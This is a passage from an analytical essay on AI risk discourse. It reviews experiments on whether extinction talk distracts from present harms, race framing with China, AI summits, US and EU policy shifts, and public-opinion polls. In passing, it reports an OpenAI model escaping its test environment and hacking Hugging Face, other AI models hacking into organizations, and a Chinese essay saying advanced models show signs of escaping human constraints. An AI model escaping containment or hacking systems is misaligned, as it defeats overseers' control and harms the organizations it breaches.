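Critics often add that companies distract people on purpose. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future dangers instead. Bender made a similar accusation to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). But the motive doesn't settle whether distraction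 happens, because a company could try to distract people and fail, and a sincere scientist could distract them by accident.

### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments to test whether talk of extinction draws individuals' attention away from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

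In each experiment, one group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introductory text. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI on up to three measures:

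- *Capability* was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- *Likelihood* was how likely the outcome was within the next ten years.
- *Impact* was how significant its effects would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that people might be confusing how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so Study 2 asked about likelihood and impact separately. Study 3 used all three measures.

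If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should give immediate harms *lower* ratings. The table shows how the headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
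| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

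A P value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for values below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so if none of them were true, about three or four (69 × 0.05) would still fall below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted P values account for the number of hypotheses tested.

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harms by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and six of the seven results for immediate harms also rose. Most of those rises could be due to chance, and four of the seven results come from the same people in Study 3. But the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 is hard to attribute to chance, and distraction would have the opposite effect. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people think worse of AI in general.

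Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said people were "much more worried" about present risks. This finding is less secure than the effect of the headlines, which comes from comparing randomly chosen groups of participants. The participants were volunteers from the Prolific panel, so their views may not match the public's, although the researchers balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

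### The result that points the other way

In Study 2, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. This is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and we shouldn't treat such a narrow miss as proof of no effect.

Study 3 measured impact again and found a rise of 0.11 points. The P value before adjustment was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about 0.29, so the effect could be anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40. That makes a fall as large as Study 2's unlikely, but doesn't exclude a small one. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points.

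The fall in Study 2 may have been chance. It may also have come from contrast, since losing a job can seem less significant to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, even though they might be just as worried about unemployment as before. In the same experiment, people's ratings of how *likely* immediate harms were rose by 0.36, though that could easily be chance too.

The experiments also differed in ways that might explain why the fall didn't recur. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms. Everyone in Study 3 was American and rated all the statements.

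Impact was probably the weakest of the three measures. In Study 3, participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about the same, even though extinction would presumably be worse than an immediate harm such as mass unemployment. Someone who rates the impact of mass unemployment as 9 has almost no room to rate extinction higher.

Hoes and Gilardi found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. This is a fair summary of their mixed results and a little more cautious than their title, which says that existential risk narratives "do not distract".

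### Attention is scarcer than points on a scale

The critics are concerned about limited attention, which separate ratings measure poorly because a person can rate every danger a 10 without having time to worry about them all. The Argument's poll of voters showed that answers can be very different when people have to choose between issues. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings and a petition among their 19 outcomes, but their published test of distraction relies on the separate ratings.

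If an editor has room for one article about AI and picks extinction, readers miss an article about biased hiring software. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by academic ethicists who blame journalists as well as technology leaders for this. To test their claim, we would need to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms instead. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but the table shows only the effects of the extinction headlines.

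The experiments also didn't measure lasting effects. Participants read five headlines that the researchers had chosen, then answered questions in the same survey. Outside an experiment, people choose what to read and see stories about AI for years. By February 2024, even the control group had probably seen plenty of warnings about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of reading a few more.

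After two years of public warnings about extinction, people still worried about jobs. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked 330 people, chosen to resemble the American population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, about their fears. They mentioned fewer job opportunities 144 times, misinformation 55 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times. But without a survey of similar people who had never heard the warnings, we can't tell whether they would otherwise have mentioned immediate harms even more.

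### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument might change people's minds more than five headlines would. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. The audience answered the same survey before and after the event.

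*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people, from an audience of about 180, gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose between broad ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

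People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. The groups are tiny, as only nine newcomers raised their estimates and two experts lowered theirs. Still, the pattern fits Field's experiment, in which short passages barely changed the opinions of people who already had experience with AI.

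This audience was very unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Their starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023, although the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. There was no control group, and people who had just heard Soares speak may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey.

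The Harvard survey is evidence that talk of extinction can increase the fear of extinction, at least for an evening. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about jobs, bias or any other immediate harm, so their survey provides no evidence about whether such talk distracts people from those harms.

### Can one concern lead to another?

Campaigners who want the public to take extinction seriously find it hard to get people's attention with it, which is almost the opposite of the problem critics describe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. People repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

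This doesn't test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, because participants compared messages and nobody measured whether reading one changed their concern about another subject. The scores are also relative, so a message could come last and still persuade some people. But talk of extinction seems less likely to capture the public's attention if people find it the least compelling theme. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the *Statement on AI Risk*. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in late August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to AI. The researchers recommend campaigning on immediate harms to win support for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

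A more recent test suggests that hearing about immediate harms first can make catastrophe more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard a script. The script began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe.

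The version used in the first round cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The version used in the second described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. People who heard this second version found catastrophe much more plausible, according to Engagious, and many were horrified.

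The researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. The researchers were also looking for an effective message in favor of regulation, so they weren't neutral about the result. But people in these groups didn't treat the two concerns as competing. They supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

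### Summits, budgets and laws

The claim about institutions is harder to test, because researchers can't randomly assign governments to hear about extinction. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue for it in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, a review of 167 papers on the harms of large AI models. They sorted the harms into 14 categories, and many of the papers focused on bias and discrimination. By contrast, they say, Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks between the G7 countries, gave priority to speculative catastrophes.

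Their review is good evidence that researchers had documented immediate harms well. But a summit about catastrophe draws attention away from those harms only if governments would otherwise have spent more time or money on them. If they would otherwise have held no summit, it may not have drawn any attention away.

Kayser-Bril points out that neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission document mentioned societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up. The order of events fits his argument, but ChatGPT came out between the 2021 document and her remarks, and could have changed politicians' minds by itself. Politicians can also add extinction to the risks they discuss without dropping the others.

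Critics don't always mean the same harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from surveillance by companies and the concentration of computing power in a few hands. A government could pass a law against deepfakes and still neglect both.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as a claim that talk of extinction has four effects, each of which draws attention away from immediate harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

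| Supposed effect | Main objections by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | Tobacco and energy executives were also influential, usually while playing down risks |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Google publicly responded to biased images from its Gemini model, and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of restricting what staff could tell regulators |
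| Politicians focus on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also reject the assumption that attention to one risk must reduce attention to another. Rules for today's AI may reduce later dangers, and a company that talks about extinction may bring on regulation it wants to avoid. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, AI researchers Brauner and Chan similarly suggest that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction.

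These objections work well against the claim that companies have a successful strategy of distraction, but less well against the claim that some distraction happens. Swoboda and colleagues point to steady or growing interest in AI ethics, but that interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. They also compare the British summit to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming rather than local pollution. But some of AI's immediate harms are international too, such as poor pay and conditions for people in many countries who label data for AI companies.

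Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination could prioritize removing biased and abusive text from training data, but this might do little to stop an AI from escaping human control, so a research team with a fixed budget has to choose between the two goals.

Budgets aren't always fixed, however. Suppose a regulator spends $8 million of its $10 million budget on immediate harms. Politicians then double the budget because of warnings about extinction, and the regulator divides the $20 million equally between immediate harms and catastrophic risks. Spending on immediate harms has fallen from 80% to 50% of the budget but risen from $8 million to $10 million. A critic could call this distraction because the share fell, and a defender could disagree because the amount rose. We would need to know how much the regulator would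 have spent on immediate harms without the warnings to settle the matter.

Price criticizes *Nature*'s editorial for a different reason, which is that *Nature* couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss the danger from AI so confidently. Price's rule about severe risks implies that anyone who wants to set aside a warning of disaster needs a stronger case than the person giving it. Managers overruled such a warning in 1986, when engineers said cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s rockets fail, and seven people died.

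This is a good reply to the editors' dismissal of existential risk, but it doesn't answer their complaint about attention. A warning can be worth giving and still draw attention away from other problems. If the danger is real, some loss of attention to those problems may be worth accepting.

### Does fear of competitors crowd out fear of extinction?

No experiment seems to have tested whether telling people that they will lose out to competitors makes them less concerned about extinction. Such warnings might reduce concern if managers who feel they have to buy AI prefer to believe that it is safe. But a warning that AI will determine which companies survive also makes the technology sound powerful, which could increase the fear of extinction.

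An article in The Wire Science makes the familiar charge that doomsaying is "great marketing", and adds that businesses that don't use such a powerful technology will fear being left behind. If so, talk of extinction would increase the fear of falling behind. Some chief executives in the Yale poll thought both that AI could destroy humanity and that their own companies were investing too little in it, so one fear doesn't always displace the other.

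*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the fear of falling behind other countries "a powerful political argument against AI regulation". But people who oppose regulation because of China can still be afraid of AI. Some conservative men in Engagious's focus groups worried that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of them favored a binding international agreement.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would randomly divide people into four groups and show them a message about losing to competitors, a message about extinction, both or neither. If half of people were initially concerned about extinction, each group would need nearly 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in that share. The researchers should also ask whether people want AI development to slow down, because a warning about competitors could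 leave their fear of extinction unchanged and still persuade them that slowing down is too risky.

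## How do the two fears shape policy?

Since 2025, the fear of falling behind has influenced policy more visibly than the fear of catastrophe. Politicians in the United States and Europe have delayed or opposed AI rules, citing competitiveness, although most Americans say they would accept slower progress in return for safety. The fear of catastrophe has led to summits, official warnings and a presidential task force, but few binding rules.

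### When the competitor is a country

In politics, the competitor people fear is another country, usually China. *Race framing* means describing AI as a contest in which the slower side loses. People who use this framing usually argue that safety rules will slow their own country down while the rival keeps going, so the rival will take the lead.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American argument about an AI race with China to 2017, when China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Executives soon used the argument against rules they disliked. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful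 models would "let China take the lead on AI". The executives also call China an existential threat to American democracy, so "existential threat" can now refer to the end of a company, of humanity or of American democracy.

Race framing can support tighter rules as well as looser ones. The Biden administration used it to justify strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that America wins if the world runs on American technology, an argument for selling more of it. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called export controls "misguided". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Since race framing has been used to support opposite policies, it probably doesn't determine which one a government adopts.

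Transformer shows that companies used the argument often, but not how often it persuaded anyone. It also isn't neutral, since its main funder pays for work on catastrophic risks and the article draws on a paper that its author co-wrote with a long-standing critic of race framing.

One case suggests that the argument has limited power. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts. The ban was one clause in a much larger budget bill, so the vote doesn't show that a majority found the warning convincing. The Senate then removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

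### Is there really a race?

The best-known early critique, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), distinguishes the dangers of a real race from the dangers of talking about one, and warns that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Talk alone can be dangerous because a government that believes its rival is racing may drop its own precautions, and the rival may then do the same.

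An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the real danger for each country was a rush by everyone to deploy unsafe AI systems, rather than falling behind. It also said there was no need to fear a robot uprising, so a person can reject the view that AI development is a race without fearing extinction.

The main reply is that the competition exists whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's national goals. How much a country would lose by being slow is less clear. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), pioneers will gain little from being first if military uses of AI spread quickly from private companies. If those uses are hard to develop from commercial technology, pioneers will keep their advantage for longer and a country that fails to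 adapt will lose more power. A company deciding whether to wait must similarly judge how easily it could catch up.

The two countries may also be competing for different things. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries and doesn't mention AGI. In its latest five-year plan, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. Published plans are also poor evidence about anything a government wants to keep secret.

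*Mutually Assured Deregulation* takes the AI race for granted but argues that a lead gained by dropping safety rules wouldn't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A supporter of the race argument could reply that with so narrow a gap, even a short delay would lose the lead. The disagreement is about how much a short lead matters. It matters very little if rivals catch up before anything irreversible happens, but a great deal if the first country to build AGI gains permanent dominance, as some of Biden's advisers believed.

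A rule's effect on a country's lead in AI also depends on how the rule slows development. Suppose one country is eight months ahead of its rival, and a new law adds two months of safety testing before each release. If work on the next model continues during the tests, the lead falls once, to six months, and stays there. If the law instead slowed research by a fifth, the leader would make 9.6 months' worth of progress each year to its rival's 12, and the lead would disappear after three years and four months. Requirements to test finished models look more like the first kind of law, so the claim that regulation will give China the lead is weakest when applied to them.

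AI rules may harm businesses less than their opponents expect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a review which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. These findings may not apply to AI, because a developer might have to withhold its best product, whereas a factory can install a filter and keep making the same one.

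A government can also slow all the AI companies under its control at once, which no single company can do. That would end the domestic race and leave only competition from abroad, which is why so much of the argument about slowing down depends on China.

### Safety, action, impact

The names of three international summits show a change of emphasis. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

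At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The same declaration opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and recommended rules that were "pro-innovation and proportionate".

The Paris declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, praised the earlier work on safety, but catastrophe was no longer a theme. Its priorities included wider access to AI, sustainability and "making innovation in AI thrive". France and the European Union also announced very large investments at the summit. The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also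 warned the summit that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces.

The New Delhi declaration's motto was a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all. The declaration focused on sharing AI's benefits, including with poorer countries, and treated security and trust as one theme among several. The United States signed this one, as did China.

The summits do not establish that the fear of falling behind pushed out the fear of catastrophe, although the order of events fits and Vance's speech is direct evidence that the US government was thinking about competition. The host largely sets a summit's agenda, and the three hosts wanted different things. France has AI companies of its own to promote, and India has hundreds of millions of people who could gain from cheap AI services. The American government had also changed three weeks before the Paris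 summit. The declarations record what governments could agree to say, and none of them was binding.

### Four American statements in ten weeks

President Trump's public position on AI risk shifted several times in the fall of 2026. On 14 September, days after the warnings from Anthropic's staff and chief executive, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

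Apart from the first, these statements are easier to reconcile than they look. A government can accept guardrails and oppose robust regulation if the guardrails are voluntary or very narrow. The task force's name would fit a group meant to prevent a dangerous superintelligence or a group meant to build one before China does. But if the danger were a hoax, there would be no reason to accept guardrails against it.

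In his November remark, Trump treated AI as a race and would accept guardrails only up to the point where America fell far behind. Nobody has said how far that is. Ortutay and Sanders report that he had also resisted a slowdown because of China, even as leaders of AI companies were asking for one so that regulation could catch up. OpenAI had made a similar argument about China in March 2025, when it warned the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Eighteen months later, its chief executive was instead saying that development should be slower than it could be.

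The dates don't establish whether public opinion caused the change from "hoax" to guardrails. In late September, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and Labow puts approval at 31%. The midterm elections were approaching, and the rejection of robust regulation came sixteen days after them, as we would expect if Trump had softened to win votes. But AI models had also recently hacked into other organizations, which would worry intelligence officials whatever the polls showed, and the AI companies were asking for help. It is also possible that Trump didn't change position much at all.

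An earlier episode shows how easily people can use a race to explain a decision after the fact. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on Inauguration Day in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks later said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 may have made the decision look wiser, but it is very unlikely to have caused it, since Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke the order.

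### Delay in Europe, warnings in China

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also banned apps that generate fake nude images of real people, from December 2026.

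European officials had two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, which would have been a problem even without foreign competition. The European Commission had also committed in April 2025 to making Europe a global leader in AI, and it presented simpler rules as a way to help European companies compete. We can't tell how long the delay would have been if the missing standards had been the only reason.

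The postponed rules mainly cover immediate harms, such as discrimination in hiring. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including models that could pose the most serious risks, had applied since August 2025. Concern about competitiveness seems to have done more to delay the rules than talk of extinction, which critics often blame for inaction on immediate harms.

China's leaders are pursuing growth and safety together, at least on paper. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. China's economic planning agency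 had earlier compared AI to the steam engine and electricity as a source of development, according to Transformer. In the same month as the essay, the agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

The essay weakens the assumption that China would ignore the danger whatever America did, although an essay isn't a law, and a government could publish warnings partly to encourage its rivals to slow down. Each country's rhetoric may also affect the other's. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it matches the process that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh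 had warned about.

### What people choose when they can't have both

Americans strongly favor safety rules in almost every poll. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% thought it was important for the United States to set guardrails for AI. Asked what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. A CBS News poll that month also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

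In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the AP-NORC poll taken the same month, 64% of adults thought AI was already developing too fast. Slower development isn't a sacrifice for people who think this, so their support for safety standards doesn't show what they would give up for safety.

Losing ground to China is a more realistic downside of caution, because it is the one politicians talk about. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which about 80% favored careful development to manage potential risks, and about 20% favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This is better evidence because the pollsters named the rival. But "careful" is an attractive word, and they didn't tell voters that being careful would mean losing. Voters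 who thought America could be careful and stay ahead would naturally have chosen the first answer.

In a December 2025 poll, far more people thought the Trump administration was doing too much to promote AI than too little (CBS News, 2025). The table compares these results with those of an international experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

| Source | Date | Choice | Safety or less speed | Innovation or more speed |
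|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI | 86% support | 9% oppose |
| Balara | December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Labow | September 2026 | Pace of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |
| CBS News | December 2025 | Administration's focus on promoting AI | 45% too much | 12% not enough |
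| Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025 | Proposed rules that put safety first, or innovation first | Chosen about 56% of the time | Chosen about 44% of the time |

The last row looks much closer than the others, mostly because of how the experiment worked. Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices. People often had to weigh safety against something else they wanted, so 56% is harder to reach here than in a survey that asks whether they agree with a statement.

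The 12-point gap between safety and innovation was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It was widest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and small in India. In China the gap was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (P = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in less developed countries put more weight on economic growth. The proposals mentioned innovation but no rival country, so the experiment measures how people weigh safety against innovation, and only indirectly how they weigh it against losing a race to another country.

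Slightly under half of adults told AP-NORC that competing with China on AI was highly important, far fewer than said the same about keeping AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% and 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more likely to do so than people under 30 (56% and 26%).

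Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12% thought the United States was. Those who chose China with the best models in mind were probably wrong, because *Mutually Assured Deregulation* described a shrinking American lead. Others may have been thinking of robots or factories. Many Americans believe their country is already behind and still want AI to slow down.

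Business leaders sound fairly confident about America's AI contest with China. At a private Yale gathering in the fall of 2025, 73% of chief executives said American capitalism could compete with China's system in AI, according to Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies*. This was another informal poll of invited guests, and those who said American capitalism could compete may not expect it to win.

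### Would talk of a race change their minds?

The polls above can't answer this because each pollster asked everyone the same question. Experiments that randomly vary the argument people hear could, but there are very few on AI policy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study that comes fairly close, in which Heinrich and Witko (2024) found that describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Framing can therefore affect opinions about AI rules, at least for some people, but that study was about jobs, not China.

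*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race by having pairs of participants repeatedly choose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew when it would finish.

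The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than those facing 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The findings about competition come from a later search through the data, so they are weaker evidence.

The clearest of these findings was that players copied their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high. The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (P = 0.048). But this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (P = 0.113). For players who had just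 chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction, with those further ahead taking more risks.

If governments behave even somewhat like these players, a rival's visible recklessness may be more dangerous than being behind, and visible restraint might also spread. That is a large assumption, because the participants played for small sums and risked only their own losses, while a real AI catastrophe would also harm other people. The game also didn't test the effect of talking about a race, since every pair was in the same race and only the level of risk varied.

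### How far does opinion move law?

Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion influences policy. Paul Burstein's 2003 review, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, found that the influence was substantial, and stronger on the issues people cared about most. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes. They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the analysis accounted for the views of wealthy Americans and organized interest groups. But average and wealthy citizens usually agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell whose opinion mattered.

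Both studies give reasons to expect the 86% to affect policy less than its size suggests. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so politicians risk little by ignoring their views on it. The opposing side is well funded and follows the issue closely. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor AI and oppose policies that would help China gain AI supremacy. Meta set up two more funds. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, more education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else, though they still preferred it. If politicians listen mainly to people like these, they will hear less demand for safety rules.

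Distrust may weaken the demand further. Bullock and colleagues found in a 2023 American survey that people who saw AI as riskier, and people who trusted the government more, were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. Many Americans now see AI as risky but do not trust the government. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, yet many adults trust neither party on the subject.

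Officials' views on AI can change quickly. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in the spring of 2022 and again a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise that large. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out and public concern about AI grew. Officials and voters read the same news, so both groups may have been reacting to ChatGPT rather than to each other.

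More support also led to far more proposals than laws. State legislators introduced 191 bills about AI in 2023, 440% more than the year before, and enacted 14, or about 7%. Most of these laws covered specific uses of AI, such as policing or deepfakes in political advertising.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed an AI safety-testing bill after a campaign that warned about China. In his veto message, however, he mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law requiring large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Lobbying, public opinion and the content of the two bills could each explain the different results, so it is hard to identify what decided them.

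The public has had a much more direct effect on data centers than on national safety standards. Opponents of data centers won nearly all of November's local ballot contests, where voters decided the question themselves and could see what would be built near their homes. National safety standards must pass a legislature whose members were elected mostly on other issues.
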